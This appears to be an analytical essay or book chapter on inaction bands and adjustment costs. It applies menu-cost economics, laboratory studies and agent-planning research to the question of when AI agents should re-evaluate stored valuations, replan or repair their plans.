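The experiment closest to a stored valuation has no adjustment cost. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2016), in *Discrete Adjustment to a Changing Environment*, asked 11 students to estimate the share of green rings in a box. The students drew 1,000 rings per session, one at a time, and could change their estimate with a slider after each draw. Before each new draw there was a 0.5 per cent chance that a different box had replaced the old one. The students knew this, but nobody told them when it happened. Reporting the true probability earned the highest reward on average.

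Every ring carries some information, so the best estimate moves a little after every draw. The students moved the slider after only about one draw in eleven, sometimes by a small amount and sometimes by a very large one. They still scored only 2.5 per cent less than an ideal statistician who used all the evidence.

Khaw and colleagues measured the gap between each student's estimate and the ideal one. The chance of moving the slider rose with this gap, but slowly. Their best symmetrical curve implies these chances after a single draw:

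| Gap between the student's estimate and the ideal one | Chance of moving the slider |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 91% |

A sharp threshold fitted the data badly. Even after Khaw and colleagues allowed for random slips, it fitted no better than a constant chance of moving, and the best-fitting symmetrical threshold was at a gap of 0.88 out of a possible 1. A smooth curve fitted far better than the sharp threshold or the constant chance, and a model in which the students economised on attention fitted best.

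Khaw and colleagues consider the objection that adjustment wasn't quite free, because moving the slider took time. Students needed 1.4 seconds for a draw when they left the slider alone and 4.4 seconds when they moved it. But the extra time should affect only when they moved it. Once they had decided to move it, they should have put it in the right place, and they often didn't. When Khaw and colleagues repeated a sequence of rings on another day, the same student responded differently to it. Inattention can explain both the irregular timing and the inaccurate new estimates.

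The inaccuracy matters for the earlier formulas, all of which assume that a fresh evaluation returns the correct value. Suppose instead that each evaluation has a random error with standard deviation s, and that the agent simply overwrites the old value with the new one. Under a timed rule, the average cost per day becomes:

φ/τ + B(s² + σ²τ/2)

The extra term, Bs², doesn't depend on τ, so the best interval between reviews stays the same. For the credits, an s of 0.05 raises the total cost from 0.0141 to 0.0166 a day. The agent could lower this cost by averaging the new estimate with the old one when the old one is recent.

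### Counting reviews and changes

Surveys ask managers separately how often they review prices and how often they change them. In the surveys that Alvarez and colleagues compiled, the median firm in the euro area reviews its price 2.7 times a year and changes it once. Neither cost alone can produce this pattern, because firms that faced only a cost of reviewing would change the price at every review, and firms that faced only a cost of changing it would review it continuously.

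In the model with both costs, the ratio of reviews to changes depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Under the model's formulas, 2.7 reviews per change implies that a review costs about a quarter as much as a change. This estimate is rough because it is close to 18 per cent, the limit below which the approximations stop working.

Any estimate of the two costs from the survey would be rough. Alvarez and colleagues say that the model can measure them "with suitable data", and a survey is not ideal. Managers answer from memory, and one may count a glance at a competitor's website as a review while another counts only a formal meeting. The firm with the median number of reviews also may not be the firm with the median number of changes, so 2.7 may not be the ratio for a typical firm.

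Alvarez and colleagues suggest a second measure that needs only a record of changes: the ratio of the most common size of change to the average size. If only changing is costly, all changes are the same size and the ratio is one. If only looking is costly, the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the ratio is close to zero. With both costs, the ratio lies in between and depends on which cost is larger. Researchers could apply the same measure to an AI agent that logs its revisions but not its reviews.

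A third check uses the age of a price. Under the visible-error formula, the hazard of a price change rises with the time since the last one. Alvarez and colleagues note that most studies of actual prices don't find this, and LeBlanc and colleagues also found a flat hazard in their laboratory.

Pooling may account for some of the difference. Suppose that half of an agent's valuations have a hazard of 1 a day and the other half a hazard of 0.1. The average hazard among fresh valuations is 0.55. After three days the agent has revised nearly all of the first kind, and the average among those it hasn't revised is about 0.16. The hazard seems to fall with age, although each valuation's own hazard is constant. Anyone estimating a hazard from a mixed log should first separate the valuations that the agent revises often from those it revises rarely.

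### What adjustment costs when someone measures it

For a long time, economists assumed menu costs without measuring them. *The Magnitude of Menu Costs* (Levy, Bergen and colleagues, 1997) measured them at five US supermarket chains. Changing prices cost the average store $105,887 a year, or about 52 cents per change. This was only 0.7 per cent of revenue but 35 per cent of net margin, because supermarkets keep so little revenue as profit.

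A law required one of the five chains to put a separate price tag on every item, which made its price changes more expensive. The other four changed prices two and a half times as often. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but its size is harder to judge. In the visible-error formula, the frequency of changes falls with the square root of their cost, so the law would have to make a change about six times as expensive to explain the whole difference. The chain may also differ from the other four in ways unrelated to price tags.

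Changing a price tag has little to do with working out what the price should be. Zbaracki, Ritson and colleagues, in *Managerial and Customer Costs of Price Adjustment*, studied that work at a large US manufacturer with about 8,000 products and a single "pricing season" each year. They interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and worked out how long each step took. Theirs is the study that Woodford cites on the cost of managers' time, but dealing with customers cost the firm far more:

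| What the manufacturer paid for in 1997 | Cost | Nearest equivalent for a stored valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information and deciding on prices | $251,250 | Making a fresh evaluation |
| Explaining the new prices to its own sales staff | $28,900 | Passing the new value to the plans that use it |
| Explaining them to customers and negotiating | $892,915 | Redoing commitments that relied on the old value |
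| Printing and distributing price lists | $43,380 | Overwriting the stored number |

Only the first row resembles a fresh evaluation. It took about 28 months of staff time. A coordinator collected competitors' price lists, sales records and costs from across the company. Analysts then simulated how each set of proposed prices would affect individual customers, which occasionally crashed the company's computer system. After this work, the firm knew its gap but hadn't yet changed a price.

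If the other three rows are counted as the cost of changing prices, they total $965,195, and reviewing prices cost 26 per cent as much as changing them. This is very close to the ratio implied by the euro-area surveys, but probably by luck. Negotiating with customers involved a good deal of fresh analysis, so part of the third row arguably belongs in the first. The manufacturer also reviewed all its prices together once a year and changed almost all of them, whereas in the model a firm with these costs should review its prices two or three times for each change.

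Every month the manufacturer sent out a supplementary price list to introduce new products and correct mistakes. It could have changed any price on that list at almost no extra printing cost, but it never did, which shows how little the physical cost mattered. Zbaracki and colleagues conclude that the costs of deciding and of dealing with customers prevented mid-year changes.

The cost of changing a price can also keep it fixed when managers know it is wrong. In one foreign country, the manufacturer was losing profits because the local currency was falling against the dollar. Managers didn't consider acting until the dollar had risen by more than 11 per cent, and they added a surcharge only after a further loss of 5 per cent. An analyst explained that reopening negotiations with customers was too costly.

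The measurements are also evidence against a single fixed menu cost. Larger price changes involved more people, more analysis and more complaints. In a year of large changes, seven people spent three days arguing about strategy, while in a quieter year three people settled it. Managers sometimes proposed smaller changes than they wanted because the larger ones weren't worth the argument. An agent with costs like these may correct only part of an error it has measured accurately, which none of the fixed-cost formulas allows.

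### Exporters and oil wells

Under sunk-cost hysteresis, a plant that has already paid the cost of starting to export should be more likely to export than an equally profitable plant that hasn't. Plants that exported last year are likely to export this year, but this may simply be because they make something foreigners want. In *The Decision to Export in Colombia*, Roberts and Tybout (1997) studied manufacturing plants from 1981 to 1989 and tried to separate the effect of having exported before from lasting differences between plants.

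The study found that previous export experience raised a plant's probability of exporting by as much as 60 percentage points. The advantage faded quickly once a plant stopped exporting, as expected if contacts and knowledge of a foreign market go out of date. This is good evidence that a plant's past, as well as its present prospects, affects whether it exports. It is weaker evidence of option value, because a plant that exported out of habit would also be more likely to continue.

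Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, distinguishes the optimal rule from habit by testing whether firms respond to expected price volatility, which firms acting out of habit would have no reason to do. An oil company can't recover the cost of drilling a well, so when it expects oil prices to be more volatile, it should wait for a higher price before drilling. Kellogg compared drilling in Texas with the volatility implied by oil futures options, controlling for the oil price and the cost of drilling. Companies drilled less when expected volatility rose, by about as much as is optimal in theory.

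A company drilling out of habit would have no reason to respond to the expected volatility of oil prices. But drilling a well can't be undone, so Kellogg's test covers only the decision to invest and doesn't show whether firms are equally rational about when to give up.

Changing the volatility could provide one more test of why the agents keep a losing reserve of credits. The experimenter would tell each agent that the gain from having a reserve will vary more in future, while keeping today's gain the same. An agent that is waiting because switching is costly should then tolerate a larger loss. Under the cube-root rule, doubling the volatility widens its band by a factor of about 1.6. An agent committing the sunk-cost fallacy has no such reason to change. An agent with a stale valuation may re-evaluate when it hears the announcement, so the test works best on agents that already know the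 current value.

### Using a hazard instead of a threshold

The sharp edge at b is still useful for estimating the typical size of an error at correction. For predicting whether a particular agent will revise a particular valuation, the Belgian and laboratory evidence favours a hazard that is above zero everywhere and rises with the gap:

hazard = a + cz²

Here a is the chance per day that the agent revises a valuation that is already correct, and c is how strongly it responds to errors. Suppose a is 0.3 and c is 20 for the agent with the credits. In calm conditions, the agent revises its valuation about every two days. An observer who saw only these revisions could fit a constant hazard of about 0.5 a day and predict revisions fairly well.

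Now suppose the provider halves its prices and the gap jumps to 0.5. The observer's constant hazard still predicts a wait of about two days, but the true hazard has risen to 5.3 a day, so the average wait is about four and a half hours. A record of calm conditions contains very little information about c because large gaps are rare in it. To estimate how an agent responds to large errors, the observer has to watch it after such errors occur or create them in a test.

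The volatility is easier to estimate. If the correct value has no drift and every revision closes the gap completely, then:

σ² = revisions per day × average squared size of a revision

This holds for a threshold, a clock or any hazard in between. Gagliardone and colleagues use a version of it to set the volatility in their model. It fails if fresh evaluations are noisy, because the agent's errors then look like movements in the correct value. With noise s of 0.05 and a review every 1.41 days, the formula would give a σ of 0.116 for the credits instead of the true 0.1.

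The hazard should also depend on what the agent can observe. Belgian firms almost certainly noticed the 2022 shock because it appeared in their own bills. If a shock is not visible in this way, a value of c estimated from announced price cuts will be far too high.

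## Estimating the band for an AI agent that replans

Some AI agents write a plan, follow it for a while and then write another. In some ways they are easier to study than firms, because their logs record each plan, how long it took to produce and how many tokens it used. Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes, and the usual unit for measuring its cost. A written plan also stores valuations. If it includes a reserve of cloud credits, the agent keeps treating the reserve as useful until it replans.

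### The four inputs in a planning agent

Each input to the formulas has a counterpart in such an agent, but the log directly supplies only the first:

| Input | Counterpart in a planning agent | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation cost, φ | Tokens and delay of working out a new plan | Read the usage log |
| Menu cost, ψ | Work thrown away, and disruption to anyone who relied on the old plan | Count the changed steps and set a price for each |
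| Volatility, σ | How fast the environment changes what the plan is worth | Re-evaluate often for a short period and measure the changes |
| Cost of an error, B | Reward lost by following the old plan | Run the old plan and a fresh one from the same starting point |

The paired runs in the last row are expensive, but a few should be enough, because misjudging B by a factor of two adds only about 6 per cent to the total cost under the visible-error rule.

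The observation cost often rises during a job, because the agent rereads a growing record. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, measured this in a simulated navigation task. Each replanning call used 2,847 tokens and took 2.3 seconds with one agent, compared with 38,924 tokens and 29.7 seconds with eight. Under the clock formula, an observation cost 13.7 times as high makes the best interval between reviews 3.7 times as long. Liu and colleagues also trained a filter that drops the less useful parts of the record. It cut the eight-agent call to 9,234 tokens, which would roughly halve the interval.

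If the agent stops work while it thinks, the time lost to delay is part of φ. If it carries on with the old plan, the new one is slightly out of date when it arrives. A delay of L days then adds Bσ²L to the daily loss, however often the agent reviews, so its best review interval stays the same. For the credits, an hour's delay adds about 0.0004 to a daily cost of 0.0141. A 30-second delay could do much more harm to a robot whose surroundings change every second.

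### The value of computation

Inaction bands and review dates are special cases of a more general rule that an agent should compute when the expected improvement in its actions is worth more than the time and resources the computation uses. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013, dating from 1987) divides the net value of a computation into the benefit of knowing more about the problem, such as which disease a patient has, and the loss from the computation itself, such as a delay in starting treatment. When delay does enough harm, it is better to act on a rough answer than to wait for an exact one.

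Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald laid the foundations of *metareasoning*, the theory of how an agent should choose its own computations. Sezener (2018) explains in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* that a computation is valuable only if it can change what the agent does. If an agent will keep its reserve this week no matter what a credit is worth, it should not use tokens this week to estimate that value.

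The rule is difficult to apply because the value of computing now depends on when the agent will compute again. Suppose the agent with the credits last evaluated them t days ago. Its expected squared gap is 0.01t, and it can remove this gap for 0.01. If it counts only the benefit over the next day, evaluating again is worthwhile once t reaches one day. If it counts the benefit over the next ten days, it should evaluate after 2.4 hours. The clock formula gives 1.41 days because it allows for the next evaluation. Sezener criticises earlier measures of the value of computation for ignoring future computations.

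An agent can't solve this problem exactly in general. Sezener cites a proof that, for a broad class of problems, choosing the best computations is harder than solving the original problem. An agent that tried to choose its computations perfectly would often do worse than one that didn't try at all, though a little metareasoning can be better than either. An inaction band is a form of metareasoning that takes little computation, since the agent works out the band once and then only has to compare its gap with the band.

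Researchers who design agents around beliefs, desires and intentions have studied the similar question of when an agent should reconsider its intentions. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared bold agents, which seldom reconsider, with cautious ones in changing environments. Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge later derived rules for reconsideration from decision theory. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, points out that this work addresses only whether to deliberate again. It doesn't compare repairing the old plan with making a new one, or include a penalty for changing plans.

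### How often a language model should plan

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) applies the general rule to language-model agents. It defines the *planning advantage* as the expected future reward under a new plan minus that under the old one. The agent should replan when this advantage exceeds the cost of planning. At the edge of an inaction band the two are equal, which is the value-matching condition.

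Their cost of planning includes tokens, delay and instability. Instability is the harm an agent does by changing plans too often, for example by walking back and forth between two goals. Paglieri and colleagues model it as:

instability cost = k × f × (1 − Q)

Here f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. The cost is proportional to f, so each new plan adds the same amount, k(1 − Q), much as each price change adds a menu cost. This amount is smaller for a better planner.

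To measure the effect of planning frequency, they had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B play 100 games of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, under each of several fixed rules:

| Planning rule | Average reward | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

The reward doesn't include the cost of tokens, and the game pauses while the model thinks. If new plans did no harm, planning at every step should have done at least as well as planning every four steps. Instead, it lost most of the benefit of planning. Noise in the evaluations can't explain this on its own, because in the clock formula it adds the same loss at every interval, so changing plans must also have reduced the reward.

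A second task, in which the model searched a partly hidden network for a target, gives some idea of that cost. The model doubled back most often when it planned at every step. But Paglieri and colleagues also suggest that so many plans lengthened the context and distracted the model from what mattered.

The best planning frequency depends on the model as well as the task. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in Crafter the more it planned, as expected if its plans were poor. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network task with no plan or a single plan at the start, probably because the task was too easy to need more. In Crafter, Gemini's score fell sharply when it planned at every step, partly because of a formatting problem in which it confused the marker for a plan with the markers for its own reasoning.

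A model asked to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose when to plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The trained model scored 0.387, slightly above the larger model's best result, and wrote 1,714 tokens, 85 per cent fewer. With the same training but no plans, it scored 0.298. With reinforcement learning alone, it scored 0.210 if it could plan and 0.274 if it couldn't, so it seems to have needed examples of planning before it could learn when to plan.

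It is less clear whether the trained model replans because its gap is large. Paglieri and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 mini, judge its plans. The trained model completed 20 per cent of them within 15 steps, up from 16 per cent before reinforcement learning, and dropped another 41 per cent for a good reason, such as meeting a monster, up from 35 per cent. It neither completed the remaining 39 per cent or so in time nor had a good reason to drop them. Like the Belgian firms and the laboratory subjects, the model may often revise when little is wrong.

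After training, the mean interval between plans was about 23 steps and the median 14, a ratio of 1.7. A fixed schedule would give a ratio of 1, replanning when a visible random walk crosses a threshold about 1.3, and a constant probability of replanning about 1.4. The model clearly wasn't following a fixed schedule. But pooling games that need different replanning frequencies raises the ratio, so the ratio doesn't show whether the model used a threshold or a constant probability.

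Paglieri and colleagues also tried deducting 0.001 or 0.005 from the model's reward for each token of planning. The penalty led to fewer and shorter plans, as the theory predicts, with little effect on the score. Under the clock formula, a penalty per plan five times as high should make the interval between plans 2.2 times as long. This is hard to test here because the model also shortened its plans, which reduced the penalty for each one. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that a trained model does some of its planning without writing it down. If so, counting only written plans would underestimate how often it reconsiders.

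### Repairing a plan or starting again

Tewari's paper applies the economics of fixed adjustment costs to plans that have gone wrong. The agent can repair the plan, replace it or abandon the goal. The choice depends on the *depth* of the damage, d, which is the share of the plan's steps that the agent has to recheck, including every step that depends on a broken one.

Repairing a plan takes little effort when the damage is shallow and more as it deepens, and the repaired plan is usually worse than a fresh one. Making a fresh plan takes the same effort however deep the damage is, but it changes more steps. Each change has a *stability price*, q, the trouble it causes people and other agents who relied on the old plan.

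Under these assumptions, Tewari proves that there is at most one threshold between repairing and replanning. The agent should repair below it and replan above it, or abandon the goal if a fresh plan isn't worth its cost. In Tewari's main numerical example, the plan has 30 steps and a fresh plan costs 3. Repair costs 6d^1.2 and reduces the plan's value by 8d^1.5. A fresh plan counts as 24 changes and a repair as 7.5d. The threshold is the depth at which the two options cost the same:

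6d^1.2 + 8d^1.5 + 7.5dq = 3 + 24q

Solving this for two stability prices, and then again with free replanning, gives these thresholds:

| Cost of a fresh plan | No stability price | Stability price of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% of the plan damaged | 65% |
| 0 | 0% | 48% |

If replanning is free and nobody relies on the plan, the agent should replan after every disturbance. If others rely on the plan, the agent should still repair it, rather than replan, until about half of it is damaged. Tewari concludes that once replanning is free, coordination is the only reason to keep a plan.

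This conclusion assumes that a fresh plan is always the best one available. In the Crafter tests, nobody relied on the model's plans and tokens didn't count towards the score, yet planning at every step made the model do worse. An agent whose plans are unreliable therefore has another reason to keep its current plan. Tewari partly allows for this in an extension where replanning can fail, which has the same effect as a higher replanning cost.

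Because of the threshold, the layout of a plan also matters. If a random step breaks in a chain of 30, the agent must recheck 15.5 steps on average, or 52 per cent of the plan. If the plan consists of three separate chains of ten, it rechecks only 5.5 steps on average, or 18 per cent. With a threshold of 32 per cent, the average break leads to a new plan in the first case and a repair in the second. An agent that has built a long chain of steps on its reserve of credits may therefore have to replace most of its plan if the reserve turns out to be useless.

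Tewari then lets disturbances accumulate and adds the option of keeping the plan unchanged. If every revision has a fixed cost and the goal is worth pursuing, there is an inaction band in which the agent should tolerate a small mismatch between the plan and the world, even though it would adopt a fresh plan if switching were free. If losses from the mismatch also grow at least as fast as the cost of repair, the band has a single upper edge. Each repair makes the plan slightly harder to work with, an effect Tewari calls patch debt. If this debt becomes costly enough, the agent should eventually stop patching and start again.

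A version with only two periods has a simple formula for the edge. Let κ be the cost of a revision and p the chance that a new disturbance undoes it before the second period. The agent should leave the plan alone if the mismatch costs it no more than this per period:

κ/(2 − p)

If p is zero, a revision made now lasts for both periods, so it is worthwhile if it saves more than half its cost in each. If p is one, it has to save its whole cost in one period. Likewise, the band around the value of a credit is wide because the correct value soon changes again. In Tewari's longer model, more frequent disturbances widened the band in 22 of 25 random examples.

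The agent in these models knows how deep the damage is. Tewari shows that when finding out takes effort, it can be worthwhile only if the agent is unsure which side of the threshold the damage is on. An agent whose plans nearly always suffer deep damage can replan without checking.

A separate program tested the results on thousands of randomly generated examples and found no violations, but they remain theoretical because Tewari fitted none of the parameters to data. The long-run model supports the existence of a band, but it has no general formula for the band's width, so it doesn't confirm the fourth-root law.

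### Tests with disrupted plans

Tewari compares the theory with the results of Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, who gave three systems travel plans that no longer worked because of a cancelled flight, a full hotel or a closed attraction. The first system made a new plan from scratch, using a language model to read the request and a constraint solver to find a plan. The second repaired the old plan with a conventional planning program and no language model. In the third, a language model edited the old plan directly. These are the results when the language model was Gemini 3.8 Flash:

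| | New plan | Conventional repair | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with one disruption | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Success with two or three at once | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Changes per successful revision, two or three disruptions | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Tokens per case, two or three disruptions | 1,594 | 0 | 67,631 |

The middle two rows give a rough stability price. With two or three disruptions, making a new plan succeeded 4 percentage points more often than conventional repair but changed about seven more bookings. Ignoring computing costs, repair is therefore better if each changed booking costs the traveller more than about 0.6 per cent of the trip's value. Many travellers would probably say that rebooking a hotel costs them more than that. But the 4-point difference comes from only eight cases out of 200, so the true break-even price could be quite different.

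The last row is evidence against the assumption that small repairs take little compute. Direct editing made about two changes but used 42 times as many tokens as a new plan. Even with one disruption, it used 17 times as many tokens to make a single change. Conventional repair used no tokens and usually took about two seconds, but it reached its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 harder cases.

Yuan and colleagues' results can't show an inaction band because every case begins with a plan that can't go ahead, so the agent never has the option of leaving a slightly imperfect plan alone. The results also don't provide a proper test of the threshold between repairing and replanning, since the cases with more disruptions also used different itineraries.

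*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) does include small disturbances. A model has to complete a travel task with the cheapest sequence of tools, and the costs or the available tools may change during the task. When nothing changed, OpenAI's GPT-5, the best of ten models, found the cheapest sequence in 95.5 per cent of five-step tasks and 74.8 per cent of eight-step tasks. In the hardest test with changing costs, it did so in only 34.9 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

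The comparison between kinds of disturbance may remain useful after the scores are out of date. Banning a tool changed the best sequence more than changing the costs did (0.54 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet changing the costs did more harm. The model received a message when a tool was banned, but it had to notice new costs for itself. Qian and colleagues think this explains the difference. If so, it is another case of costly observation. Avoiding a banned tool may also be easier than adding up a new set of costs.

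Their measure of success would penalise an agent for using an inaction band, because it counts any departure from the cheapest sequence as a failure, even when switching would save almost nothing. GPT-5's failures seem to have been mostly minor. In the unchanging eight-step tasks, excluding runs with redundant calls, it overspent by about one-eighteenth as much as a simple rule that always picks the tool with the lowest average cost.

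Other agents replan in response to failure. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), an agent working on live websites could replan once, after failing repeatedly at the same subgoal. This raised its success rate substantially, even though the new plans were less like those written by humans. Aghzal and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the agent had learned by exploring the site. Repeated failure is an easily detected sign of a large gap, but it appears only after the error has already affected the agent several times.

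Liu and colleagues combine triggers with a minimum wait. A failure, a hazard or a regular timer can prompt their controller to consider a new plan. The controller then allows one only if enough steps have passed since the last call and the last change of plan, though repeated failures can override the wait. They tested it on a real robot arm:

| Method | Success at picking fruit | New plans per attempt |
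|---|---|---|
| One plan, never revised | 8% | 0 |
| Replanning without the controller | 24% | 3.4 |
| Replanning with the controller | 40% | 1.9 |

The robot did best with a moderate amount of replanning, as in Crafter. But the system with the controller also shortened the record that the model had to read, so the waiting periods may not explain all of the improvement. In an easy simulated navigation task, replanning did not raise the agent's success rate, which was 53.3 per cent both without it and with four or five new plans per attempt.

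None of these studies shows a threshold. To look for one, an experimenter would have to change the agent's environment by many different amounts, including some too small to matter, and record how often the agent replans after each. Khaw and colleagues did much the same with students and boxes of rings. With an AI agent, the experimenter could also restart from the same saved state hundreds of times and so estimate the adjustment hazard far more precisely.

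### What cheaper computation would change

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose the cost of correcting a stored valuation consists entirely of computation and falls at the same rate. The edge of the visible-error band depends on the fourth root of this cost, so the band would narrow 1.9-fold a year. The time between corrections depends on the square root, so the agent would reset its valuation 3.6 times as often. For the cloud credits:

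| | Now | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a correction | 0.01 | 0.00077 | 0.0000046 |
| Edge of the band | 0.157 | 0.082 | 0.023 |
| Average time between corrections | 2.45 days | 16 hours | 75 minutes |
| Spending on corrections per day | 0.0041 | 0.0011 | 0.00009 |

After three years, computation would be about 2,200 times cheaper, but the agent's errors would be only about seven times smaller. The errors of an agent that reviews its plan at regular intervals would shrink at the same rate.

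The forecast assumes that the agent keeps making the same kind of evaluation. Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed level of performance, so an owner who switches to the newest model every year may pay as much per evaluation as before. The same could happen if the agent thinks for longer or reads a longer record each time. In either case, its evaluations might become more accurate, but it would have no reason to make them more often.

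The environment's volatility also has to stay constant. If σ rose 3.6-fold in a year, the band would stay as wide as before and the agent would make corrections 13 times as often. This could happen if the environment consisted largely of other agents that were also replanning more often. Higher stakes would instead narrow the band further.

The most doubtful assumption is that computation is the whole cost of a correction. Suppose that looking and changing each cost 0.01, and that only the cost of looking then falls. As it approaches zero, the smallest gap worth correcting rises from about 0.075 towards 0.157. Large errors no longer go unnoticed, but the agent knowingly leaves bigger ones uncorrected than it did before. Its total cost falls from 0.018 a day towards a minimum of 0.0082.

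In some organisations, most of the cost comes from work other than computation. At the manufacturer that Zbaracki and colleagues studied, gathering information and deciding on prices made up about a fifth of the cost of the yearly price review. Cutting that part to a thirteenth would have reduced the total by only 19 per cent, because the firm would still have had to negotiate with its customers.

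An AI agent may not bear such costs itself. If its objective includes tokens but not the trouble it causes others, its band will narrow as tokens become cheaper, and it will change its plans more often than the people who depend on them want. Tewari recommends charging the agent for every step it changes, at a rate based on what the change costs everyone else.

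## Recognising valuations that no trigger reaches

Making computation easier reduces an agent's errors only if something prompts the agent to compute. The rules so far depend on the agent eventually comparing its stored valuation with what the means now contributes to its ends. Some agents never make this comparison. Others make it using evidence filtered by their own choices, or using other stored valuations that are also out of date. The error can then grow far beyond the band.

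### Values with no record of their purpose

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan modelled decision-making as a competition between two systems, which *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes as a "tree" and a "cache". The tree system builds a model of the task and searches it for the best sequence of steps. The cache stores only which action promises the higher payoff in each situation, and keeps no record of what the action leads to. Researchers call the cache *model-free*. After each outcome, a typical model-free learner moves its stored value part of the way towards the payoff it received:

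new value = old value + α × (payoff received − old value)

This formula has no term for the agent's ends, so if they change, the stored value stays the same until the agent takes the action again and experiences the outcome at its new worth.

Suppose a model-free agent values a spare cloud credit at 1.00 and draws on its reserve about once a month, when a job overruns. The user's needs then change, and a credit is now worth 0.50. If the learning rate α is 0.1, each overrun removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the agent needs about seven months to halve it. Telling the agent about the user's new needs doesn't help, because it has no model to update with that information.

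Even if the agent used a credit every day and the payoff exactly equalled the correct value, its root-mean-square error would still be about 0.21 just after each update, whereas an agent that sees its gap never lets the error exceed 0.157. A higher α would reduce the error here, but with noisier payoffs it would make the stored value jump after every lucky payoff.

Psychologists test for cached values with *outcome devaluation*. In the usual design, which *Dopamine, psychosis and schizophrenia* describes, a person or a rat learns that two actions earn different outcomes. The experimenter makes one outcome less desirable, then offers a choice between the actions. Healthy subjects favour the action that earns the other outcome. After extensive training, however, devaluation has no effect on the action, according to *Hierarchical Action Control*. A model-free learner can learn the outcome's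 new value only by experience, so this insensitivity appears only in tests where the experimenter withholds the outcome.

*Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation* reports a human version of the test. Each stimulus signalled both a response and the outcome it would earn, and some outcomes had lost their value. Participants were supposed to respond only for outcomes that were still valuable, but they sometimes responded for the others too. Of the 23 participants in the main brain-scan comparison, 16 made such slips. Brain regions associated with control and inhibition were more active when the outcome was worthless than when participants responded for a valuable one. This fits the idea that people have to suppress a stored response. If participants remembered which outcomes were worthless, the effort of finding out can't explain the slips.

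Failing a devaluation test doesn't prove that an action has become a habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* notes that the subject may instead have trouble recalling what the action leads to, or acting on what it has learned.

*The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* describes an early proposal that the brain relies on whichever of the two systems makes less uncertain predictions. Long experience makes a cached value seem reliable, and it still seems reliable when the agent's ends change. An agent that worked this way might be least likely to re-evaluate the means it had used most.

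### Passing a change along

Moore and Atkeson (1993), in *Prioritized Sweeping*, proposed an algorithm in which a change in one stored value can trigger the re-evaluation of others. The learner keeps a model of which situations lead to which, including a list of each situation's predecessors. When a situation's value changes, each predecessor gets a priority equal to its chance of leading there multiplied by the size of the change. The learner recalculates the highest-priority values first, until it has used up its allowance of computation.

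For example, suppose a spare credit has a 40 per cent chance of leading to a finished job, and the value of a finished job falls by 0.5. The credit's stored value gets a priority of 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). A means with only a 2 per cent chance gets 0.01 and may wait indefinitely. The queue therefore acts like an inaction band whose edge depends on how much else needs refreshing.

Moore and Atkeson compared prioritized sweeping with several other algorithms in an earlier conference paper, *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*. In a maze with 4,528 positions, it needed 59,000 observations before 98 per cent of its decisions were optimal. The best version of Dyna, an algorithm that also refreshes stored values from a model, needed 245,000, although both could refresh ten values per observation. In a maze with 117 positions, prioritized sweeping was slower than Dyna. In another task, extra computation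 was of little use once prioritized sweeping had dealt with the important changes. Raising its allowance from 100 refreshes per observation to 2,000 reduced the experience it needed only from 14,000 steps to 13,500.

Re-evaluation starts only when the agent observes something. If the user's wishes change and the agent sees no sign of it, the queue stays empty. A log would show that the agent updated some valuations within minutes of an event and left others untouched for months.

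### Evidence the agent stops collecting

Even an agent that re-evaluates regularly can be wrong for a long time if its valuation determines what evidence it gets. An agent that overrates an option keeps using it and discovers the mistake, but one that underrates the option stops using it and learns nothing more about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot-stove effect* and proposed it as an alternative explanation of why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change.

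Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, and so is worth 0 on average. Many agents each try it once, try it again only if the first result was +1, and then average their own results. Half of the agents stop after one try with an estimate of −1, a quarter end with 0 and a quarter with +1. The average estimate across agents is −0.25, even though each agent calculated its own average correctly.

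An agent can come to undervalue an option by sampling it less after poor results, even without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. If payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate averages −0.14, and about 59 per cent of learners end with an estimate below zero. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation. A Bayesian learner, which gives each sample its proper weight, is right on average. But Denrell proves that, if the payoffs and the learner's initial beliefs are normally distributed, most such learners still underestimate the option when they sample more after good results.

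If the option's value never changed, more samples would eventually remove the bias. When the value changes, the old evidence also becomes less relevant while the agent avoids the option. Suppose the agent must hold a reserve of credits to learn how much it gains from one. With switching costs of 0.01 in total, it drops the reserve when holding it loses 0.042 a day. A day later, there is a 20 per cent chance that holding a reserve would gain the agent more than 0.042 a day, enough to justify adopting it again. After 100 days the chance is 47 per cent, and the agent is missing an average gain of about 0.38 a day.

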